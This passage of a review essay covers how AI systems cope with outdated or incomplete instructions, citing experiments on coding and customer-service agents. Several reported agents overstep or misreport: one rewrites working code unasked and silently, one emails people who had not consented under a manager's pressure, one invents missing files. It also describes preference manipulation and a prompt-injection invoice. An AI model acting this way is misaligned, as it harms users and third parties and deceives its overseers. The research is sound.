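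The coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic, running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (from OpenAI, running GPT-6 Sol) each attempted every project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's standing instructions included an extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagreed, and to list the disagreements in its final reply.

| Result | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
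|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% of their choices matched the code. Claude Code nearly always pointed out the conflict but still mostly followed the file. In one reply, it listed the modules that still used logging as violations of the instruction file. But it followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, perhaps because mistakes there do more damage, though the experiment did not test the reason.

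Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it changed the existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 cases when Xu and Wu restored them. In one project, the agent had replaced a set of named values with plain text, and the tests could no longer find those values.

Xu and Wu were following up a study by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, in which a repository contained both a written engineering standard and working code that contradicted it. Agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it required worse code. For example, they stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code safely counted whole cents. The agents were therefore not just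 writing whatever they considered good code.

Mohammadi and colleagues also measured the harm from a bad standard. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard matched the code, in 33% when they had only the code to learn from, and in 0% when the standard required the worse form. They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place.

That advice fits the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, in which the standard was wrong about every contested convention, but most real files are only slightly out of date. If one rule in a file of ten were outdated, then at the rates they found, an agent with the whole file would get nine decisions in ten right, while an agent without it would get about three right. Deleting the file would help only if more than two-thirds of its rules were wrong. Removing or correcting the outdated rule would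 be better than either keeping the file unchanged or deleting it.

### Authority rather than perception

Claude Code's replies show that it noticed the conflict and still followed the file. Xu and Wu argue that the file had more authority than the code. Claude Code places the instruction file in a user message, with a preface that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file, and developers train models to give tool output less weight than instructions.

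This ranking protects users against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that an agent will read. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line telling the agent to send the company's passwords to an outside address. An agent that gave the invoice as much authority as its user might obey. Under the ranking, the agent should treat the invoice only as information.

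The same protection makes it hard for an agent to use facts to correct its instructions. "Use print for progress messages" originally described how the project worked, but it was phrased as a command. After the team switched to logging, the description was false but still had the authority of a command. The code showed the current practice, but the agent treated the code as information rather than as instructions, as it did the text of the invoice.

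Xu and Wu predicted from this account that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction giving the code precedence would reverse the result. Both predictions held, but the second would also be likely under other explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues had left open whether agents prefer a written standard because of its authority, because it is prose rather than code, or because of the order in which they read the two. An agent that preferred prose would probably still obey an explicit rule to follow the code. A more decisive test would move the same convention into an ordinary document that the agent has to open with a tool. Claude Code's emphatic preface is not essential to the result, because Codex CLI adds nothing like it and followed the file even more often.

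Following the file may also not have been a mistake. An instruction can conflict with the code because the team wants to change the code, as in some of the projects that Ghimire and Damian examined. To an agent in Xu and Wu's experiment, an outdated file would have looked much the same as one describing changes the team wanted, and the agent worked unattended, so it couldn't ask. Following the file and reporting the conflict, as Claude Code did, is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, and much easier to defend than rewriting working code without reporting the conflict.

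The extra sentence would cause the opposite error in a project whose instructions describe changes not yet made in the code. It would lead an agent working for the team that was removing the MUI library to write new code that used MUI, and the team would learn of the conflict from the agent's reply. Xu and Wu tested only projects with outdated files, so they measured the sentence's benefit but not this harm. The cashier follows what she heard at the meeting because it is more recent and because her manager has the right to change the limit, so she needs no general rule about whether cards or meetings take precedence.

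### Outdated lines from real projects

In these experiments, an agent could follow the outdated convention without getting an error, but many outdated instructions name a folder or command that no longer works. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three such lines from active open-source projects for *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. Each line was correct until a documented change to the code, so all three count as drift. The maintainers had since edited the files, in one case 13 times, without correcting the lines.

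The researchers tested three outdated lines of instructions. The first gave a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, the second gave the wrong location for a piece of code, and the third described how to add a component in a folder that no longer existed. The researchers asked two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, to fix small bugs that they had planted in the code. They ran each of 22 tasks with the line outdated, corrected and removed, for 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

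| Instruction | Outdated | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line when their task led them to it. They used the old test command in nearly every run that included it, because they needed to test their fix. No task required the file in the code-location line, so the agents never looked for it. With the outdated procedure, they entered the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

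The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 then found the current one, typically within two further steps. The only extra work that Mehtiyev and colleagues could measure was for Sonnet with the outdated test command, which made 7.8 tool calls instead of 5.8. That difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

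More worryingly, Sonnet's first check of the fix tested nothing in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command in the instructions. The command returned an error, but the agents had passed its output through a program that shortens long text, and the computer reported that program's success instead. Sonnet read the output and ran the right tests afterwards, but an automated monitor that counted test commands would have recorded the failed command as a check.

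Deleting the test command did not reduce Sonnet's work, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. After the researchers removed the line about the old procedure folder, some agents still guessed the folder from the project's layout. Correcting a line therefore worked better than deleting it, as the example of the ten rules would suggest.

These results are reassuring about outdated instructions that cause errors, but most changes to values don't cause any. If the refund assistant sends a customer with a 70-euro refund to the manager, every tool works normally, and the assistant has no missing folder to search for.

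### A constraint that nobody wrote down

Instructions can also omit a rule, perhaps because the organisation adopted it after writing them. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* tested the effect of this in a simulated asset management firm in Hong Kong. An agent had to email a quarterly update to the firm's clients. It could lawfully contact only current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main comparison, 14 of the 415 fictional contacts met all three conditions.

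One version of the system prompt stated the task and the three conditions in a single sentence. The other stated only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then complained repeatedly that the agent had reached too few people. The manager never told it to drop a condition, but did once ask it to use what was in the system and do what it could.

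| System prompt | Complaints | Runs that contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 3 | 2 of 15 |
| Conditions stated | 6 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions omitted | 6 | 13 of 15 |

The fair comparison is between four breaches and thirteen, a large difference that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The paper's summary instead compares two breaches in fifteen with the thirteen, but those agents faced different amounts of pressure. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, 131 of whom had not demonstrably consented. Under Hong Kong law, marketing to people without their consent can lead to three years in prison.

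The agent seems to have known enough to avoid this. When its prompt stated the conditions, it sometimes cited Hong Kong's privacy law, which the prompt did not mention. It once excluded three people because their records gave no date for their consent, a stricter standard than its instructions set. The same model presumably had this legal knowledge when the prompt omitted the conditions, but it rarely acted on it. Law is among the clearest sources of implied terms, so this is some evidence that an agent can know an implied term and still not apply it under pressure.

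Even with the conditions stated, the agent searched for people outside the permitted group in all 15 runs with six complaints, although it usually decided not to email them. Someone who reviewed only the sent emails would have missed these searches.

The experiment didn't test the vague prompt without complaints, so it can't show whether the omission alone would have caused breaches. Nearly all the runs used one DeepSeek model. The author scored the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. An early version of the simulation returned the most eligible contacts first, which made the agent look more careful than it was, and the author had to discard dozens of runs.

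The conditions applied from the start, so the vague prompt was incomplete rather than outdated. But a firm that adopted a consent rule last month and never updated its prompt would give its agent equally little guidance, so the experiment suggests what could happen after such a change.

### Learning the required policy from feedback

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can learn from corrections without its written policy being rewritten. The study used tau-bench, a test in which a simulated customer asks an airline or shop for help. The agent has to follow a written policy while using tools to change bookings or orders, and an answer key gives the correct actions.

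Choi and colleagues distinguish the specified policy, $\pi_{\text{spec}}$, from the required policy, $\pi_{\text{req}}$, which is what the organisation really wants. Each policy permits or denies an action $a$ in a situation $\sigma$. The gap between them is the set of cases in which they disagree:

$$\text{Gap}=\{(\sigma,a):\pi_{\text{spec}}(\sigma,a)\neq\pi_{\text{req}}(\sigma,a)\}$$

For the shop that never edited its refund prompt, this gap includes every refund between 50 and 100 euros that the assistant could approve without a manager.

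The researchers found their gaps by examining tasks that four leading models kept failing. In ten of them, the written policy conflicted with the answer key:

| Written policy | Answer key |
|---|---|
| Insurance refunds cancellations for health or weather reasons | It also covers reasons such as a work conflict |
| Customers can exchange an item only for a different version of the product | A customer with a broken item can have an identical one |
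| Passengers who complain of a delay and want to change or cancel can receive $50 | Eligible passengers receive it even if they keep the booking |
| Passengers cannot change their destination | They can switch to another airport in the same city |

They wrote three variants of each task, so an agent could not succeed by memorising one customer's case.

The system, also called PolicyBank, first derives notes from the written policy and arranges them by type of action, such as cancelling an insured booking. The agent looks up the relevant notes during a conversation. Afterwards, a second model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, which consists of a pass or fail and an explanation of what should have happened. The second model then adds a note, revises one or leaves the notes as they are, while the written policy stays the same throughout.

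| Domain and model | No memory | Best rival memory system | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 45% | 78% |

These figures are success rates on the variants. The rival systems mostly help an agent carry out tasks more skilfully, and two of the three learn only from successful attempts, so they discard the failures that would reveal a gap. PolicyBank did not make the agents worse at the benchmark's original tasks.

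Gemini 3 Pro solved 90% of the airline variants when a person had written out the correct policy for it. Measured against that result, PolicyBank achieved 82% of the possible improvement, the figure that Choi and colleagues emphasise. But the chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts was 48% with PolicyBank and 87% with the human clarification, which is only about 55% of the possible improvement on that measure.

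PolicyBank relied heavily on the developer's explanations. With only pass-or-fail feedback, Gemini's success rate on the airline variants was 31%, and its chance of four successes in a row was zero. PolicyBank can apply what a developer says about one customer to the next customer with a different problem, but it cannot discover the required policy unless somebody who knows that policy reviews the agent's work and objects.

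The agent can also learn too much from one correction. After a developer told it that it should have cancelled an insured customer's flights, it allowed cancellations more freely and approved one for a passenger who was not entitled to it. After a second correction, it distinguished unforeseen reasons for cancelling from voluntary ones. Experienced staff also learn by trial and error, but in a live system real customers would suffer from the agent's errors between corrections.

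### Whose requirement the answer key records

Choi and colleagues treat the answer key as the required policy, but the key may record only one person's interpretation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found seven airline tasks in the same benchmark for which the policy supported more than one defensible answer. Three of those seven are among the ten tasks that Choi and colleagues used.

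Two of these three tasks involve the $50 payment for delays. The policy mentions the payment in connection with changing or cancelling a booking, so agents usually withheld it from passengers who did neither. This was wrong according to the answer key, which agents across three models matched in 1 of 24 attempts at these two tasks. Cao does not consider the agents' reading a mistake, since a careful employee might have read the clause the same way.

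The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven tasks but not the policies. Two of the revised tasks depended on the same clause but required opposite answers. Choi and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They state in one place that insurance should cover "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", and in another that any reason the customer gives is enough.

PolicyBank can evidently bring an agent's interpretation of a policy closer to its developer's. This is useful if the developer's interpretation matches the organisation's. If the complaints and fraud teams gave conflicting feedback, the agent might revise the same note back and forth. Choi and colleagues leave the problem of unreliable feedback to future work.

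### Overriding a policy trained into the model

Xu and Wu's sentence and PolicyBank both change the text that a model reads. Some organisations may prefer to train a long policy into the model, because a model has to process its whole prompt every time it is used. Some commercial policy prompts run to about 50,000 tokens (word fragments). In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this that shortened prompts by up to 97%. They also tested what happened when a new policy replaced the trained one or overrode part of it.

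The researchers tested Qwen-3-32B, a model anyone can download and retrain, on artificial policies full of nested conditions. With the policy in its prompt, the model completed 53% of tasks. After ordinary training on worked examples, it completed at most 2% under a replacement policy and none under a partial override. With the researchers' improved training method, it completed 5–8% under a replacement policy and 9–25% under a partial override.

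With the same improved method, the model completed up to 47% of tasks under the policy it had learned, so hard tasks alone don't explain the low scores. The model also kept its general ability to follow instructions, as its score on a standard test of that ability hardly changed. If an organisation trained its policy into a model this way, then published a new policy and put it in the prompt, the model might rarely apply the new policy correctly.

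This is limited evidence, from one run per setting with one fairly small model. A failed task also doesn't show that the model followed the old policy, since it might have mixed the old and new policies or made an unrelated error. Partial overrides succeeded more often as training data grew, rising from 9% to 25%, so a different training method might solve much of the problem. Still, these new instructions usually failed, whereas a single sentence reversed the agents' behaviour in Xu and Wu's experiment.

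### How agents compare with staff

Staff keep outdated rules workable by noticing when a rule doesn't fit, working out its purpose, using their discretion to depart from it, and taking responsibility for doing so. The experiments suggest that agents have more trouble using discretion and taking responsibility than noticing a bad fit or working out a rule's purpose.

Agents often notice a problem when they can see evidence of it, but they notice missing information less reliably. Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a coding task depended on and recorded whether the agent reported that it could not continue. Claude Opus reported this in all eight runs, Claude Sonnet in two of eight, and Codex CLI, using GPT-5, in none of eight. Claude Haiku invented the missing files in three runs. Some of the agents that did not report the gap may have noticed it and guessed anyway, but their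 users still would not have known about it.

Agents can also interpret a rule by its purpose, but not reliably. Given only the flawed policy, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 30% of the airline variants, while Gemini 3 Pro solved almost none. In the Hong Kong simulation, the agent often argued that the manager's request for bigger numbers could not make ineligible people eligible.

Latitude is more of an obstacle. Xu and Wu's agents could identify the convention in the code and follow it accurately, but few did so until an extra sentence in their instructions allowed it. An organisation can decide how much latitude to give its agents, much as an employer does for its staff. However, the extra sentence grants latitude for a whole category of conflicts, while the cashier uses hers only where she has a reason to think the card is wrong.

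Agents were worst at reporting the problem. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, agents used the outdated line in 133 runs but mentioned it in their final reply in only 21 of them. No reply suggested correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Sonnet usually mentioned the old test folder if it encountered the problem while checking its fix, but never if it did so earlier, while reproducing the bug. Haiku sometimes pointed out other outdated parts of a file and said it had left them alone because they were not part of the task.

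That restraint is understandable, because the researchers had asked only for a bug fix, and many teams would object to an agent that edited its own instructions. Agents may also report much more when asked. In every run that included Xu and Wu's sentence requesting a list of conflicts, the agent produced one. Staff don't always report problems either, as in Allegheny County.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as Cao points out, the agents lack the background knowledge and access to supervisors that employees rely on. Xu and Wu's agents had nobody to ask, and the manager in the Hong Kong simulation answered questions with replies such as "Use your judgement". A new cashier who had missed the meeting and could not reach her manager would probably follow the card too.

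### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments reproduces a gradual change. In Xu and Wu's projects, all the existing code used one convention and the file prescribed another. A real team may take a year to move from one to the other, and partway through, half its modules might use print and half logging. An agent told to follow the existing code would then find support for either choice. An organisation's standards can change just as slowly, and its recent decisions will then reflect a mix of old and new standards.

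None of the experiments includes a change of values either. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied folders that had moved, and the required policy in PolicyBank stays the same throughout. Choi and colleagues suggest that their method would extend to new rules after deployment, but did not test this. No agent had to work out from a staff email or a run of unusual decisions that its employer now cared more about wrongful checks than missed fraud. Two experienced employees might disagree about what such evidence meant, and an answer key with one correct response per task cannot allow for that disagreement.

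The tests are also short. Even the six complaints in the Hong Kong simulation represent a single working day. In the longest session that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, they gave an agent sixteen rules and then up to 96 unrelated tasks, one after another. The agent followed every rule to the end in all seven trials. This result is encouraging about goal drift, but it doesn't show how agents handle specification drift.

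## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

An organisation can try to keep a specification up to date by monitoring and reviewing the system, designing it so that people can change it later, letting staff override it, or building it to learn what people want. Each approach suits some kinds of change better than others. Most of the evidence is about falling accuracy, with very little about changing values.

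### Statistical alarms

A statistical alarm compares a system's recent data with earlier data and alerts somebody when the difference passes a set limit. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed procedure for medical AI that its makers retrain on new patients' records. Whenever a batch arrives, the software retrains the model, then checks whether to release the new version and, separately, whether the model already in use is still safe.

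In the main demonstration, the model predicted sepsis. Afdideh and colleagues tested every version on the same 4,067 patients, whose records they never used for training. The first version detected 72.3% of sepsis cases, and this sensitivity became the reference for later versions. The main checks on a new model ran in this order:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 65% | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below the reference | Clinical review |
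| Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| None of these | Approve |

An alarm goes off if the deployed model's performance on the latest patients drops too far or the drift score exceeds 0.90.

To calculate the drift score, the software compares old and new patients on each of 34 inputs, such as temperature, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between two distributions:

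$$D=\max_x\,|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of patients with a value of $x$ or less. With 34 tests, chance alone would make a few inputs appear to have changed, so the software applies a stricter threshold to each one. The published scores match the share of inputs that met this threshold. For example, a score of 0.412 corresponds to 14 of the 34.

Afdideh and colleagues tested the score on real data from two hospitals, using limits they had set at the first. In 100 batches of patients from the first hospital, the score never passed 0.30, so there were no false alarms. At the second hospital, batches of 100 patients never passed 0.30, batches of 200 passed it 11% of the time, and batches of 500 always passed it. A ward that admits 100 patients a month might therefore wait five months for a dependable warning. The score depends heavily on the amount of data,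 and the same difference between hospitals produced an average score of 0.15 with 100 patients and 0.54 with 1,000. The score never reached the limit of 0.90, so it would not have set off the more serious alarm when the model was moved to another hospital.

The main demonstration covered 11 versions of the sepsis model. The first six used ordinary records from one hospital, but the researchers set up the other five to produce particular decisions, in some cases by corrupting the data. Those five show that the rules work as written, which is all that Afdideh and colleagues claim for them. Oddly, a version with a sensitivity of 70.2% went to clinical review, but the next, at 69.7%, was approved. A simpler set of rules that the researchers tested for comparison would have sent both to review.

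A second demonstration, on brain scans, shows that a benchmark can become outdated too. Each new model had to do at least as well as the last released one on a fixed set of scans. The released model scored 0.742, where 1 means perfect agreement with experts about the tumour's outline. A model four versions later scored 0.931 on the newest scans, but the software rejected it because it scored only 0.707 on the fixed set. The newest scans came from different patients each time, so the 0.931 doesn't prove that this model was better. But if a hospital's patients have changed permanently, a fixed benchmark could keep an outdated model in use.

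The drift score covers only the inputs, so it would miss a change in how symptoms relate to disease or in the hospital's values.

### Scheduled reviews and triggers

Somebody usually has to ask about a value change to discover it. The insurer's managers could reconsider the costs behind the fraud threshold at a scheduled review. If changes happen at random times, a yearly review finds them after six months on average, and a quarterly one after about six weeks.

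Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest monitoring values directly, using large surveys such as the World Values Survey, and ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in written sources even where the texts don't name them. These methods might have detected the slow shift in opinion about race in medicine, but they are unlikely to reveal that one insurer's board has changed its mind.

A review trigger links the check to the change. The organisation records which law or policy each rule depends on and who must re-examine the rule when that law or policy changes. The shop could then refuse to raise its refund limit until someone had confirmed that the card by the till and the assistant's prompt both showed the new figure. A trigger can catch value changes and context changes, but only if someone makes them formally.

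There seem to be no trials of such triggers. The nearest evidence is from the coding projects Ghimire and Damian studied, where most corrections to outdated instructions came in the same commit as the code change. This supports making the revision part of the change, because people seldom return to it later.

However, a trigger depends on a complete record, and one forgotten prompt is enough to make it fail. It also misses gradual changes that nobody announces, so an organisation would still need scheduled reviews. Even ordinary monitoring may be uncommon. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of prediction models in real clinical use and found that few described any ongoing monitoring.

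### Planned changes in medical software

Regulators can discourage revision by requiring new approval for every significant change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to avoid this with predetermined change control plans, for which it issued final guidance in August 2025. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what their effects might be. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The guidance is not legally binding.

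Such a plan suits performance drift better than a change of values. It could, for example, let a manufacturer retrain a sepsis model every year within agreed limits. But a hospital that wanted the software to predict a different outcome would presumably need a new submission, because the FDA would have judged the plan against the old purpose.

The FDA's system for reporting harm has a related gap. A gradual decline in accuracy is not an "adverse event", so manufacturers have no event to report. Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, reviewed 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether these devices were safe and effective.

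In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act adds continuous monitoring and documented control of changes. Under the Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in advance do not need a fresh assessment. Most organisations do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

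The AI Act's exemption will not give European manufacturers the same freedom as an FDA plan. They must also satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, and Afdideh and colleagues note that no EU law yet has an equivalent of the FDA's plans. It is also unclear which changes are "substantial" enough to need reassessment.

### Design for later change

An organisation that has noticed a change still needs a system it can revise. Van de Poel proposed adaptability, flexibility and robustness as technical features that help technology cope with changes in values.

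A technology is adaptable if people can alter the technology itself, for example by changing an app's settings. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* gives the example of a caregiver who stops putting efficiency first and wants to turn off some of her equipment's automated features.

Flexibility in use means that people can use the same technology in different ways. Van Der Weij and colleagues mention a thermostat that residents can adjust by hand, which helps if they come to care more about saving energy. Similarly, a court could stop using a risk score to decide whom to jail and use it to decide who should get a lift to the courthouse.

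A design has value robustness if it remains good enough when people rank or interpret their values differently. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend choosing the option that does best on average across several possible sets of values. The insurer's fraud threshold shows what this would cost:

| Threshold | Cost under the original priorities | Cost under the new priorities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
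| 0.2 | 320 | 860 | 590 |
| 0.5 | 420 | 540 | 480 |

The robust choice is a threshold of 0.5. It costs 100 more than necessary until the priorities change and saves 320 afterwards, so the insurer should choose it only if it expects the new priorities to apply for at least 24% of the time the threshold is in use (100 divided by 420). If the threshold is easy to adjust later, the insurer would do better to start at 0.2 and move it when necessary.

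Robustness in the usual engineering sense means that a technology keeps working when conditions vary, as with a building whose energy use stays steady in a changing climate. It can make value change harder to handle, because designers may achieve it by removing settings that people would later want to change.

Adaptability and flexibility can help with almost any change once somebody has noticed it, while value robustness works without anyone noticing but covers only the changes that the designers imagined. Van Der Weij and colleagues give examples but do not compare systems that have these features with systems that lack them. The kidney formula suggests that adaptable software is not enough, because reprogramming the formula was easy and most of the delay came from testing, approvals and patient records.

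### Human override

Many governments rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised that staff keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection.

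An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reviewing it. When people do review the decisions, they often follow the system's bad advice, even after training. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Some studies found that explaining how a system reached its answer increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

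Green also sees a contradiction in the task itself. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to identify its bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions.

Staff sometimes succeed anyway, as Green acknowledges the call screeners in Allegheny County did. Workload seems to matter. Amusa and colleagues describe a warning system at two Duke University hospitals that issued 175,357 alerts, including more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the system had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. At a San Diego hospital, a sepsis model sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month. The nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly, and deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, though other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

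The Duke nurses may have been right to ignore the alerts, since many of these patients were probably stable. If so, their overrides spared patients pointless interruptions, and the 86% override rate was evidence that the threshold was too low. A high override rate can serve as a warning if someone who can change the threshold looks at it.

Green's evidence is strongest for prediction errors. Many of the studies asked people to make forecasts and scored their accuracy, so the scores could not reflect the value of an override made because the organisation no longer wanted what the system was predicting. A benefits officer can know that parliament changed the rules last week without being able to forecast better than a model. Staff should therefore be better at correcting for an announced policy change than at catching subtle errors.

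Green also found in experiments that risk scores led judges, law students and other people to give more weight to risk than they otherwise would, apparently without realising it. A judge who knows that the county now cares more about defendants' liberty may therefore still concentrate on the risk score.

Relying on overrides can also shift blame from the system to the people using it. After faulty facial recognition led to a man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. This should stop agencies from adopting some systems that are wrong from the start. An agency would have to repeat the process after adoption to catch drift.

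### Systems that learn what people want

Another approach is to build a machine that is uncertain about its objective. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of this, now usually called an assistance game. In the model, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with several guesses and revises them as it observes what the person does, asks questions and receives corrections.

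An AI assistant has a reason to ask about its specification if it is unsure whether the specification is still current. Suppose an outdated refund limit would send 50 customers a week to the shop's manager unnecessarily and waste two minutes of her time on each. Asking the owner about the limit takes ten minutes. If the assistant thinks there is a probability $p$ that the limit has changed, it expects to waste $100p$ minutes next week by not asking, so asking is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 10%. If it assumes a 1% chance of change every week, it will reach that point 11 weeks after the last answer. If it instead assumes the limit is unknown but permanent, it will ask only once.

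Most research makes the second assumption. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that AI developers normally represent a person's preferences with a single reward function that never changes. They replace it with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, which can change over time and which the machine's actions can influence.

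It is then unclear which preferences the machine should serve. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule the Alice who is speaking or abandon the one who planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible answers and found a flaw in each:

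| What the machine serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It gains by making the person easier to please |
| Their final preferences | It has even more freedom to manipulate them |
| Their initial preferences | It may prevent them from changing their minds |
| The preferences they would have had without the machine | It can't help them improve on those |
| Current preferences, without influencing them | It may have to do nothing |
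| Only the next moment's preferences | It is less capable and can still manipulate |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody must choose the version |
| Only what every version prefers to inaction | It may have to do nothing |

The first flaw appears in a simple example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps scores

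$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

The total is positive from the third step onwards, so a machine that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob. Asking him again would not reveal the problem, because by then he would approve. A scheduled review has the same weakness if its attendees have spent years adapting to the system.

The last approach in the table is the most cautious, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes it as evidence that robustness alone makes alignment trivial without some way to judge changes in preferences. But the approach doesn't always lead to inaction. If the insurer checks no claims, it misses 155 frauds, at a cost of 620 under both the old and the new priorities. The approach therefore permits a threshold of 0.5, which costs less than 620 under either set of priorities, but forbids 0.2, which costs 860 under the new ones. If a future board might consider a wrongful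 check more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed fraud, the approach would forbid 0.5 too, and the insurer could check nobody.

In principle, a system that learns can follow both value changes and context changes, as long as people express them, but there is little practical evidence that it would do so reliably. Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple, and PolicyBank's agents improved mainly because a developer who already knew the required policy explained their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

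### Who may authorise a change

Unlike Alice, an organisation usually has rules about whose decision counts. When a board lawfully replaces its predecessor's priorities, its systems should normally follow the new ones. The case is harder when new leaders want to misuse the system, like the insurance managers who want to investigate every claim. Making the specification easier to revise helps them too.

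*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes a less obvious danger, that new leaders can get around an AI system's legal checks without rewriting them. A government that uses AI for administrative decisions has to check them against the law, usually by turning broad legal texts into standard criteria that pass or flag each action. A later government can draft a questionable measure, see whether the check flags it, and reword it until it passes. Automating the check removes much of the resistance that leaders who wanted to target their opponents would face in a traditional office, where they would have to persuade many officials, some of whom might refuse or talk to the press.

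Peterson models the search mathematically. For one administrative procedure, the chance that at least one harmful measure succeeds is

$$\pi=1-(1-\rho\psi)^M$$

where $M$ is the number of attempts, $\rho$ the chance that an attempt is harmful and passes, and $\psi$ the chance that it then lasts long enough to matter. Suppose $\rho\psi$ is 1%. Fifty attempts give about a 40% chance of success, and fifty attempts at each of ten procedures give more than 99%. A limit of five attempts per procedure reduces these figures to 5% and 40%. Peterson therefore recommends limiting how many drafts officials can test, separating the people who run the checks from those who carry out the policy, and making it quicker to challenge and reverse harmful measures.

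In the model, better records for outside overseers always reduce the risk, while more uniform criteria make loopholes easier to find and reuse. A reform that does both may help at first and later do harm. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and Peterson has not tested them on a real government. An appendix shows that the harm can disappear if clearer rules close loopholes quickly enough.

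Freezing a rule stops bad leaders from rewriting it but gives them time to learn its weaknesses. Some of the protection therefore has to come from people outside the leadership who can see what is happening and reverse it.

Different changes also need different levels of authority. Once the shop's owner has raised the refund limit, an employee can correct the prompt without further debate. A change in the insurer's priorities is a new decision, and it should need a stated reason, a date and approval from someone outside the fraud team. The FDA's plans divide authority similarly, since the regulator approves the limits and the manufacturer acts within them.

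It can be hard to tell a correction from a new decision. If the fraud team has too much work, an engineer might raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 and record the change as routine tuning. That would reduce the workload by two-thirds, but the insurer would then be treating a wrongful check as just as bad as a missed fraud, without anyone on the board having considered the question.
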